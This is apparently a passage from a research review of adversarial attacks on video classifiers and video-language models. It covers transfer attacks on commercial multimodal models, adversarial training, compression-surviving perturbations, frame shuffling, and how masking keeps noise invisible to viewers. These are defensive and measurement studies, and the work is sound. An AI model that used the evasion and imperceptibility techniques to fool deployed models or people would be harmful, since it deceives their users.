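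The attack transferred better to TV-L1 up to ε = 0.015 and better to Farneback above that. Inkawhich and colleagues had fine-tuned FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1, which might explain the better transfer to TV-L1 at small budgets, but they say the reason for the reversal is unclear. At ε = 0.035, refreshing the gradient lowered accuracy by a further 6 points on TV-L1 and 3 on Farneback, compared with nearly 13 on FlowNet2. The smaller gains still required some access to the target, because the attack checked the target's label after each frame.

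Success is also low at small budgets in recent transfer attacks on still images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an iterative, targeted attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models whose parameters are not public. In a pilot with 100 image pairs, the average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. At 16/255, going from 50 to 300 steps raised success from 29.0% to 60.0%, but 500 steps reached only 62.3%, still below the 80.0% at 32/255.

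Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 2018 ones, since a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer. But both experiments suggest that attacks with a budget of 4/255 may have little success when transferred from another model, even though that budget is ample against an ordinary classifier whose gradients the attacker knows.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by including attacked videos in its training. For each training video, the software searches for a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed video:

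min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Kinfu and Vidal compared several ways of doing this on UCF-101. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with the budget in gray levels.

| Training | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| Budget 8, step size tuned for the strongest attack | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
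| Budget 8, step size 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 during training | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |

Adversarial training made attack success rise more gradually with the budget. At 4 gray levels, PGD succeeded on 97% of the videos that the ordinary classifier had labeled correctly, but on only 38% for the classifier adversarially trained with a step size of 8. At 15 gray levels, its success rate on the adversarially trained classifier reached 83%. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by 28 percentage points.

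Training on the strongest attacks reduced accuracy on unaltered videos to 28.8%, although Kinfu and Vidal had expected it to produce the best classifier. Under attack at 8 gray levels, this classifier labeled fewer videos correctly than the one trained with a step size of 8, even though the attack's success rate against it was lower (52% compared with 64%). The success rate can mislead because it counts only videos that a classifier labeled correctly before the attack, and this classifier had far fewer of those.

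They also trained a network to remove perturbations before classification, which raised accuracy at 8 gray levels to 63.8%. They acknowledge that the attack didn't target this network. An adaptive attack would compute gradients through both networks, so 63.8% may overstate the system's robustness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, extended these tests to Video Swin, a transformer. They reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by replacing the iterative attack with a single gradient step from a random starting point. A classifier trained this way can suddenly lose its resistance to iterative attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. To reduce the risk, they shifted the fine detail in each training video by several frames, mixed some of it across space and time,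 and penalized the classifier for giving different predictions on differently perturbed versions of the same video.

They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at budgets from 10/255 to 16/255. On UCF-101, accuracy was:

| Video Swin training | No attack | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | 3.08% | 2.42% | 1.98% |
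| Iterative adversarial training | 40.22% | 27.14% | 25.82% | 23.52% | 22.09% |
| Their full single-step method | 61.65% | 46.15% | 42.42% | 39.23% | 37.25% |

Their method took 115 minutes to train, compared with 372 for iterative adversarial training. All three classifiers were weak for UCF-101, on which Kinfu and Vidal's network reached 92.3% after training on a much larger dataset, so it is uncertain whether a stronger transformer would keep its accuracy as well.

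Wang and colleagues also report accuracy under PGD, but some of those figures are hard to interpret. On HMDB-51, a benchmark with 51 actions, one adversarially trained 3D-convolution network correctly classified 15.72% of unaltered videos and 26.42% of videos attacked at 10/255. An attack that raises the loss shouldn't raise accuracy by about 11 points. The two figures may come from different test conditions, so a success rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

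### Compression, resizing and frame sampling

The curves so far assume that the perturbation reaches the classifier intact, but most video passes through a codec, software that compresses it for storage or streaming. A codec predicts much of each frame from neighboring frames and stores the difference, called the residual, with limited precision. Suppose it stores one component of the residual in multiples of 10. If a perturbation moves this component from 0 to 3, the codec rounds it back to 0, but if the perturbation moves it to 6, the codec rounds it to 10. Small perturbations are therefore more likely to vanish, and an attacker who ignores compression may need a larger budget.

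Kinfu and Vidal tested compression as a defense on 100 videos. The one-shot attack reduced accuracy from 93.0% to zero, but with compression, accuracy under attack was 48.6%. Compression lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by only 0.4 points. It made no difference against PGD confined to a patch of the frame, where accuracy was 7.0% with or without compression. These figures are averages over several attack settings, so they don't show how accuracy changes with ε.

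In *RoVISQ*, Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of compression instead of the budget. They used codecs built from neural networks and tested black-box attacks on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures. Against a SlowFast classifier, an earlier attack called U3D succeeded on 10.2% of videos at the heaviest of four compression settings and 60.2% at the lightest. Their own attack, computed on a different classifier, succeeded on 73.2% at the heaviest setting and 81.5% at the lightest.

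Chang and colleagues' attack survives compression because its search includes the codec. A neural codec is differentiable, so the attacker can pass gradients through the classifier, the decoder and the encoder back to the original pixels. The attack optimizes groups of frames together because an error in one decoded frame carries over into the prediction of the next. The version in this test also aimed to make the compressed video larger. The perturbations were also tested on the conventional codecs H.264 and H.265, but those tests measured picture quality and file size, not how often the classifier was wrong.

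Chang and colleagues' targeted attacks on three UCF-101 classifiers succeeded 92.0% to 93.2% of the time with no defense. When they also compressed each frame as a JPEG image before video compression, the success rate fell to between 74.8% and 80.1%. JPEG compression alone lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered videos by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

Resizing can remove a perturbation. If software shrinks a frame by averaging blocks of four pixels, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 cancel out, while four changes of +8 still average to +8. An attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in the gradient calculation, which gives the changes to all four pixels in a block the same sign. None of the budget sweeps described here measured the effect of resizing separately.

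Frame sampling creates a similar problem, because the classifier may sample different frames than the attacker expected. *FeatureFool* avoids this by adding the same pattern to every frame. *From Pretrain to Pain* tests its attack against dropped frames, shifted timing, smoothing and resampling. On average, the attack still did more damage than the others compared, both with and without prior knowledge of these changes. The tests don't show how much extra budget would make up for the lost attack success.

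### Why shuffling the frames weakened an attack

Reordering a video's frames can disrupt an attack without altering any pixel values. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four classifiers all labeled correctly. They ran I-FGSM with 30 steps at ε = 4/255, then shuffled the frames of the attacked clips.

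Their full defense replaces short runs of frames with runs from randomly chosen nearby positions, repeats this ten times and combines the predictions.

| Classifier | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, shuffled | Unaltered, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 90.8% |

These classifiers rely heavily on objects and backgrounds, so they can still recognize unaltered videos whose frames have been shuffled. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each clip with copies of one of its frames, every classifier still labeled more than 60% of the videos correctly.

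The perturbation depends heavily on frame order, partly because it forms a pattern over time. Forcing I-FGSM to use the same perturbation in every frame raised accuracy under attack on I3D from 0.3% to 17.9%. The position of each frame's perturbation in the clip matters more than its change from frame to frame. In another test, each new clip repeated a single frame from an attacked clip. The perturbation still matched the picture beneath it, but it now also filled positions the attack hadn't designed it for. Accuracy on I3D rose to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for repeated unaltered frames.

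Shuffling the frames protected X3D the least, because a perturbation made for one frame also tends to work in nearby positions on that model. An attacker might get the same advantage on other classifiers by using a static perturbation, which stays the same when the frames are reordered. At 4/255, a static perturbation fooled I3D on 82% of unshuffled videos. Hwang and colleagues don't report its success rate on shuffled ones.

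The paper also reports an adaptive attack that averages gradients over many random shuffles. It was weaker than ordinary I-FGSM against all four defended classifiers. I3D's accuracy, for example, was 97.6% under the adaptive attack and 94.1% under I-FGSM. The paper suggests that there are too many possible orders for the attack to cover. But an attacker who knows about the defense can still use ordinary I-FGSM, so the adaptive attack wasn't the strongest available.

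The static patterns in *FeatureFool*, a later study, fooled two classifiers on 70% to 74% of videos across three datasets, and on 62% to 66% after shuffling. Some of the errors after shuffling may come from the shuffling itself. The perturbations were also larger than in the 2021 study. The reported picture quality implies a typical change of about 9 gray levels, more than twice the maximum that Hwang and colleagues allowed. In a separate test on one classifier, success rose steadily with the pattern's strength. Neither study varied the budget while shuffling, so it isn't known how much of the lost success a larger ε would restore.

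### Recent sweeps on transformers and video-language models

Most budget sweeps from 2025 and 2026 use iterative attacks. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) tests three models that answer questions about video, using 200 driving videos and budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 out of 255. With 20 steps, the success rate rose with the budget on all three models. With the budget fixed at 16/255, more steps generally raised the success rate too. On another driving dataset, adding a component that targets changes over time raised success from 57.6% to 83% on Video-LLaVA and from 64.7% to 96.5% on Qwen2-VL.

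Attack success can vary widely at the same budget. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, seven transfer attacks on Video-LLaVA at 8/255 had average success rates between 15.8% and 42.1% over the same 20 tasks. The paper's own attack also reached 48.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 mini for questions about actions, but at 16/255. Comparing those figures with the Video-LLaVA results would not show the effect of the larger budget, because the model changed too.

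*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies targeted attacks at smaller budgets, no more than 4/255. The attacker tries to make a model describe a different image or video. One of the paper's methods computes the loss on the model's text output and optimizes all the sampled frames together. Plinskiy and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary video classifiers at one fixed budget and found success rates above 60% on many current models.

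No sweep of FGSM budgets on a transformer for action recognition or on a video-language model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *CAM-VFD* tests FGSM at 2, 4 and 8 gray levels, but on a fake-video detector. In the nearest result for action recognition, Wang and colleagues ran the one-shot attack on Video Swin. It reduced accuracy from 59.89% to 19.34% on UCF-101 and from 49.59% to 16.90% on HMDB-51, success rates of about 68% and 66%. These rates are close to the 2018 result at the smallest budget, but one budget per dataset is not enough to tell whether the curve has the same shape.

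A sweep over budgets would take little computation because FGSM uses the same gradient signs at every budget. Each clip needs only one backward pass, plus one forward pass for each value of ε. The sweep would be most informative if it included budgets of one, two and three gray levels.

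## How human visibility thresholds are measured

Many papers call a perturbation imperceptible because the researchers looked at some examples and saw nothing odd. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026), for instance, concludes from a visual comparison that FGSM is imperceptible at ε = 0.2. That could mean 51 gray levels or about 13, depending on whether ε applies to raw or standardized pixel values. A reader who sees the noise on a different screen cannot settle the disagreement.

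To measure whether a perturbation is imperceptible, a study must give observers a task, describe the viewing conditions, and report a noticing rate and a false-alarm rate. The noticing rate is the share of altered images that observers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they call altered. The visibility threshold is the perturbation size at which the noticing rate reaches a chosen level under those conditions. It can change with picture size, screen brightness and viewing time.

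Instructions also affect whether people notice a perturbation. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that operate phone apps, tested whether people notice a low-contrast perturbation at the top of an app's screen. Of 186 people who looked at screenshots, 88.7% at first reported nothing abnormal. The rest pointed to other things, such as a missing back button, so nobody had noticed the perturbation. After the researchers pointed out its position, 37.1% still could not see it, and about another 21.5% had to zoom in or raise the brightness first. The share of people who saw the perturbation in the same picture therefore rose from zero to about 63%.

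A perturbation can also, in principle, influence how people perceive an image even if they can't point to the change. Google DeepMind (2024) ran controlled experiments on whether subtle adversarial changes affect perception.

### Four kinds of task

In a yes/no task, observers see one image and decide whether someone has altered it. This is closest to ordinary viewing, since a person watching a video rarely has the original to compare. But the answers depend on how willing people are to say yes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, replaces the yes or no with a 5-point scale of confidence that the image is modified. Each participant rates 106 images, chosen at random so that they may never see both versions of the same picture. Six of the items are attention checks, and a participant who fails two counts as inattentive.

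Attacks are usually easier to detect in a side-by-side comparison because observers can search for differences between the original and the altered copy. *IAP* (2025) used this method to test an attack that changes only a patch of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, judged 20 pairs by answering whether the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They detected the paper's patches 4.2% of the time and those of another attack 94.5% of the time. A few answered "both" for the paper's patches, which *IAP* attributes to growing suspicion over repeated comparisons.

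In a forced-choice test, observers know that one of two images is altered and must pick it, even if they see no difference. Someone who can't see the difference will be right half the time, so the chance level is known, and a general tendency to say "altered" no longer improves their score.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used a design close to this one. The attack alters photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original beside its altered copy and either picked the altered one or said the two were the same. With 780 judgments at each budget, they answered correctly 35.0% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

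The paper treats 35% as chance performance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference would score 0% by always saying so, or about 50% by guessing between the two images. Whether 35% reflects guessing depends on which wrong answers volunteers gave. If they picked the original as often as the altered copy, they probably saw no difference. If they picked the original only 5% of the time and otherwise answered "the same", many of the correct answers came from people who saw the change.

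In rating tasks, observers score how bad the change looks. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated 31 pairs on a scale where 1 meant imperceptible, 2 meant perceptible but not annoying, and 3 meant perceptible and annoying. The mean rating was below 2 at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gray levels and above 2.5 at 16 and 32. Observers can notice a perturbation even when its mean rating is below 2. If half the ratings are 1 and half are 2, the mean is 1.5, but observers noticed the change half the time.

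Ratings work better for comparing attacks than for finding a threshold. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used them to compare attacks. The study's 72 participants saw each image for 2 seconds, then had 10 seconds to score the artifacts from 1 to 5. Fixing the viewing time prevents some participants from studying an image for longer than others.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

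Suppose an observer judges 100 altered and 100 unaltered images, and labels as altered 80 of the altered images and 30 of the unaltered ones. The 80% hit rate overstates how well the observer can tell them apart, because it leaves out the 30 unaltered images that the observer also labeled as altered.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their readiness to say yes. It assumes that each image gives the observer some impression of being altered, and that the strength of this impression varies from image to image along a bell curve. Altered images have a curve of the same width but with a higher average. The observer says "altered" whenever the impression is stronger than some personal cutoff. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

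d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the observer above, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37. Other invented observers show why both rates are necessary:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to say "altered" | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| More cautious | 53% | 10% | 1.36 |
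| Guessing, usually "altered" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| More sensitive | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

The cautious observer distinguishes the images as well as the first observer does, despite reporting a perturbation much less often. The guesser reports one as often as the first observer but can't see it at all.

The formula applies to yes/no tasks, and other tasks need their own conversions. In a forced choice between two images, an observer with a d′ of 1.37 should be right about 83% of the time.

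### From a curve to a threshold

Plotting the noticing rate against ε usually gives an S-shaped curve, which psychologists call a psychometric function. It starts at the false-alarm rate, because the image is unaltered when ε is zero, and rises toward 100% as the perturbation becomes obvious. Rounding removes changes smaller than one gray level, so the curve has no points between zero and one gray level.

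A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate. In a two-alternative forced choice, researchers often set that rate by convention at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfect performance, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Observers still sometimes detect smaller changes and miss larger ones, so a researcher who wants almost nobody to notice a change would have to choose a rate much closer to guessing.

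### A survey with 330 participants

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice perturbations at the budgets most common in attack research. They recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific. Each person saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed with ε at 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, and said whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed.

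The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels and came from a pool of 1,000, with five for each of 200 species. Before starting, participants saw an unaltered image next to one perturbed at 8/255, and then another unaltered image next to one at 1/255, to show them that the change could be hard to see. Some participants received images made to fool the classifier ResNet50, and the others received images made to fool the classifier DenseNet121.

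Participants missed most of the small perturbations but noticed a majority of perturbations at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations as large as 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. Attackers may not need perturbations that large, since in Redgrave and Czajka's separate tests an attack at 1/255 cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained bird classifiers from 73.7% to 0.15% for ResNet50 and from 76.9% to 0.05% for DenseNet121.

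The paper plots the false-alarm rate but doesn't state its value, so the 80% noticing rate can't be converted into an exact d′. It would give a d′ of 2.12 with 10% false alarms, but only 0.84 with 50%. The false-alarm rate matters because four out of five images in the survey were altered, and a participant who called every image perturbed would have noticed 100% of the perturbations. Most participants can't have done this, since they missed most changes at 1/255. If the noticing rate rises with ε as expected, the false-alarm rate, at ε = 0, should be no higher than the noticing rate at 1/255, and therefore well under half.

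The paper also doesn't name the attack used to make the survey images. It uses PGD to train classifiers and AutoAttack to test them, so the survey probably used one of these rather than FGSM.

Participants may have noticed the perturbations more easily because they had seen examples of what to look for and saw each photograph five times, so they could compare one version with their memory of another. But they used their own screens, and a small picture on a dim phone could hide a change that would be clear on a large monitor.

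### The 2015 estimate of 15 gray levels

An early estimate for single-step perturbations was much higher. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) inspected a few hundred adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs and judged that perturbations built from the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, become visible at about 15 gray levels. They called this a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network.

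They also examined perturbations from L-BFGS, an older optimization method that concentrates the change on the object. These became slightly visible in almost all cases once the average change per pixel passed 15, at which point the largest change was about 100. The sign perturbations spread the change evenly, so both figures were about 15.

The estimate affected Luo and colleagues' conclusion that not every image has an imperceptible adversarial perturbation. With perturbations no more than slightly visible, the three networks they tested still listed the correct label among their top five guesses for 10% to 20% of images. That share would have been larger with a threshold of 4 gray levels, because accuracy fell as the perturbation grew.

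*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used much the same method on attacks against classifiers that read ballots. From example images, it concludes that perturbations from an iterative attack are imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. So researchers inspecting their own examples have twice put the threshold between 8/255 and 16/255, but most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed perturbations at 4/255.

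The largest part of this gap may come from how the threshold is defined. Luo and colleagues describe their L-BFGS threshold as the point where the perturbation is visible in almost all cases, and they may have applied the same standard to sign perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka's participants still missed nearly a fifth of the perturbations at 8/255, so the size at which they would notice almost every one could plausibly be close to 15. The estimates of 15 for nearly all images and 4 for most images could then lie on the same curve of detection rate against perturbation size.

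Inspection also has problems. The researchers didn't mix in unaltered images at random or count yes and no answers, and the few observers all knew how the pictures had been altered. Expert knowledge should make noise easier to spot, so it doesn't explain why the researchers' thresholds were higher. They may have looked at smaller pictures, or called noise "visible" only if it would bother a casual viewer.

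### Same or different

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a more controlled test based on just noticeable differences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. Each differing pair contained a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and an adversarial version of it, in random order. The researchers also included pairs of identical images to measure false alarms.

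Without the blank screen, the altered pixels would appear to jump when one image replaced the other. Observers in this test had to rely on memory, and a second is too short to examine a picture closely.

Workers made about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs, covering seven types of attack at three budgets each. When an attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 gray levels, workers answered "different" for 7% of pairs. This rose to 11% at 4 levels and 39% at 8. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of the identical pairs. At the largest budget for each type, the share of pairs judged different ranged from 25% for one of Laidlaw and colleagues' own attacks to 75% for an attack that shifts colors.

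| Study | Task | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | One image, yes or no | mostly missed | most noticed | over 80% | not tested | plotted only |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Two images in turn, same or different | 7% | 11% | 39% | not tested | 4.1% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Two images side by side, three answers | not tested | 35.0% | 60.8% | 88.3% | not measured |

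At 8 gray levels, the noticing rate is about twice as high in Redgrave and Czajka's survey as in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. This doesn't mean that Redgrave and Czajka's participants were twice as good at seeing the perturbation, because Laidlaw and colleagues' workers may simply have been reluctant to say "different" after such a brief look. Their 39% noticing rate with 4.1% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.46 under the yes/no formula, slightly higher than for the invented observer with 80% hits and 30% false alarms. A conversion designed for same/different tasks would give a higher value still.

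The perturbations may also have looked different. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradients tend to follow the shapes in a picture more closely. Noise that follows an object's outline may be harder to recognize as noise than an even grain across the sky. Neither study tested this, and the two used different photographs.

### FGSM and iterative attacks at the same ε

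No observer study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure FGSM separately. The recent data on how often people notice perturbations come mainly from iterative attacks, which may be less visible than FGSM at the same budget because they don't always use the full amount.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) lists the average change that five attacks made to images under a cap of 16 gray levels. The averages ranged from 0.031 to 0.060 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 to 15 gray levels. A full FGSM step under the same cap would average close to 16 gray levels, so a viewer might see twice as much change from FGSM as from the attack with the lowest average.

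Attacks with the same budget can also produce different noise patterns. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) attacked a photograph of peppers at 16/255 and measured how strongly pixel values varied over short distances. FGSM raised this measure to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean-image value, and PGD to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. FGSM left nearly uniform fine noise over the whole picture, including smooth areas with little detail to hide it.

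That result comes from a single image and a measure designed for software rather than people, but it suggests that a threshold found with an iterative attack will be too high for FGSM. This makes Luo and colleagues' estimate of 15 for sign perturbations harder to reconcile with the lower figures from iterative attacks, unless Luo's team used a much stricter standard for "visible". Showing the same observers FGSM and PGD versions of the same photographs, mixed with unaltered copies, would easily settle the question.

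### How the picture hides the noise

The visibility of a change depends on what surrounds it, an effect called masking. In luminance masking, the brightness of the surrounding area determines how large a change must be before people see it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula for this threshold that depends on I, the brightest value in the 3 × 3 block of pixels around the change:

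threshold = 17 × (1 − √(I / 127)) + 3, if I is at most 127

threshold = 3 × (I − 127) / 128 + 3, if I is above 127

| Surrounding gray level | Threshold in gray levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 32 | 11.5 |
| 64 | 7.9 |
| 127 | 3 |
| 191 | 4.5 |
| 255 | 6 |

According to this formula, a change of 8 gray levels is visible only in plain areas brighter than about level 63, and a change of 4 is visible only in plain areas between about 113 and 169.

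The rise in the visibility threshold toward white fits Weber's law, which holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of its intensity. The law doesn't predict the rise toward black. One likely reason for that rise is that gray levels near black produce very little light on an ordinary display, so reflections from the room can easily mask it.

Texture also makes changes harder to see, an effect called texture masking. Liu and colleagues changed 3 × 3 blocks by 100 gray levels in smooth and textured parts of an image. The blocks were easy to see in the smooth part but difficult to recognize in the textured part. They use the standard deviation of nearby pixel values to estimate how much change a region can hide. This value is close to zero on a plain wall and much larger on gravel or leaves.

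Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, combine the two effects into a separate threshold for every pixel. If T is the threshold due to texture and L is the threshold due to luminance, the combined threshold is

T + L − 0.3 × min(T, L)

The subtraction allows for overlap between the effects. With T = 10 and L = 4, the threshold is 12.8 gray levels. Their printed luminance formula omits the "+ 3" for dark areas, which is probably a misprint because it makes the threshold fall to zero at 127 and then jump to 3. They argue that giving every pixel the same bound is incompatible with human vision, and they scale each step of their attack by the local threshold instead.

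Visibility also depends on color. People are most sensitive to changes in green, then red, then blue, and a standard conversion from color to gray weights them at 0.587, 0.299 and 0.114. With a budget of 8, FGSM might raise all three values of a pixel by 8, which raises its brightness on this scale by 8. It might instead raise red and blue by 8 and lower green by 8, which also uses the full budget but lowers the brightness by only 1.4 and mostly shifts the color.

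These models are better at showing where noise will stand out than exactly how large it must be for someone to see it. Wang, Feng and colleagues let their attack exceed the modeled thresholds because occasional excesses did little visible harm in informal trials. Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022) multiply a similar map of thresholds by 3 in *Active Image Indexing*, which alters photographs to make copies easier to find in a database. The luminance thresholds come from experiments on uniform backgrounds, while adversarial noise can brighten one pixel and darken the next. From far enough away, the eye blurs these changes together, so the same noise may be visible up close and invisible across a room.

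### From still images to video frames

An average noticing rate can hide large differences between pictures. If observers notice 50% of perturbations at some ε, they may have an even chance of noticing each one, or they may notice every perturbation on half the pictures and none on the rest. In the second case, an attacker could choose footage on which the perturbation goes unnoticed. Measuring the rate for each picture would distinguish the two cases, if enough people judged each picture.

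The choice of photographs therefore affects the threshold. Faces have smooth skin, while a bird may sit among leaves or against an empty sky. A video can include all of these within a few seconds. If a camera pans from dark woodland, with pixel values around 20, to a plain wall at 127, luminance masking alone would put the threshold at about 13 gray levels in the woodland and 3 at the wall. A constant perturbation of 8 gray levels would then be hidden at the start of the shot and visible at the end.

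The size of the picture on screen is another difference. Redgrave and Czajka used images of 224 × 224 pixels, the size that many video classifiers receive. If a player stretches such a frame to fill a monitor, each altered pixel becomes a small block that is easier to see. If the attacker instead perturbs a high-resolution original, the noise can be much finer. Video also adds changes between frames, which a test with still images cannot measure.

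## What viewers notice when the frames move

A visibility threshold measured on still images may not hold for video. A person can study a still for several seconds, but a video frame stays on screen for only about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. Movement in the scene can hide noise that would be obvious in a still, but noise that changes from frame to frame can look like flicker. The threshold for video could therefore be higher or lower than the one for stills, depending largely on how the perturbation changes over time.

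### How motion hides noise and exposes it

The visibility of a very short flash depends roughly on the size of the change multiplied by its duration. This rule, Bloch's law, holds only up to a limit of about 30 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the lighting and the pattern. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, a change of 16 gray levels lasting one 33-millisecond frame should be about as visible as one of 5 gray levels lasting three frames. This comparison is rough because gray levels aren't proportional to the light a screen emits.

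The eye averages over successive frames, which weakens noise that changes at every frame. Suppose an attack moves a pixel value up or down by 8 gray levels at random in each frame, and the eye averages over three frames. The averaged noise then has a typical size of 8/√3, or about 4.6 gray levels, while a pattern that stays the same in every frame keeps its full size of 8 gray levels.

Flicker can make a perturbation visible. People are most sensitive to flicker over large areas, at around 10 cycles per second, and much less sensitive to fast flicker in fine detail. A color offset that reverses at every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video flickers at 15 cycles per second, and a viewer may well see the whole picture pulse. In FGSM noise, neighboring pixels often change in opposite directions, so more of the flicker may blur together and go unseen. Results for whole-frame flicker therefore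 may not apply to pixel noise.

Some methods use the scene's movement to hide a perturbation. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* reuses one pattern across neighboring frames and multiplies it at each pixel by 1 + γM, where M is the measured motion, from 0 to 1, and γ is a small constant. This makes the pattern slightly stronger in moving regions, on the assumption that fast movement masks fine distortions.

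Movement can expose a static pattern, because the pattern stays fixed to the screen while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window. People are very good at separating patterns that move differently. In *Time Blindness* (2025), six participants watched videos that hide words and objects in moving noise, and identified the words with 98% accuracy and the objects with 92%. These results show that motion can make noise easier to interpret, but they don't measure how often people would spot an adversarial pattern, because the videos were meant to be readable.

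Software measures of flicker differ in how they treat a static pattern. *PPEDCRF* (2026), which perturbs video backgrounds to hide where someone filmed them, calculates the average change in pixel values from one frame to the next, so a static pattern would add nothing to the score. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, redrawn for every frame, scored 9.06, and the paper's own more structured noise scored 4.80. Two independent draws of that Gaussian noise differ by 9.03 on average, so almost all of the 9.06 comes from the noise.

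*FeatureFool* instead uses optical flow to align neighboring frames before comparing them. A static pattern can raise the resulting score whenever the scene moves, because aligning the scene shifts the pattern out of place. On one classifier, the score rose from 2.0 to 10.6 as the attack's strength increased tenfold. Neither measure was calibrated against viewers in these tests, so it isn't clear at what score viewers would notice flicker.

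Early attacks on video classifiers showed that a static pattern can work about as well as one that changes between frames. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), a perturbation designed to disrupt one chosen class succeeded on 87.58% of that class's clips when every frame received the same pattern, compared with 87.52% when the pattern could vary. The paper calls the static version "quasi-imperceptible" based on example frames, but printed frames can't show how a pattern looks against a moving scene.

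Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* that separate noise on each frame is easier to notice because neighboring frames are normally so similar. They leave the original frames unchanged and add a few perturbed frames at the end with text such as "thanks for watching", which they expect most people to ignore.

### One altered frame

An attacker can avoid continuous flicker by perturbing a single frame. Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Just One Moment* on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, ten for each action. They ran I-FGSM for 30 steps on one frame of each 32-frame clip, using the position where each classifier was most vulnerable.

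| Classifier | Frame altered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31st | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29th | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1st | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

The budgets are in gray levels, and the percentages are attack success rates. Even attacks limited to 2 gray levels in one frame fooled every classifier on most videos.

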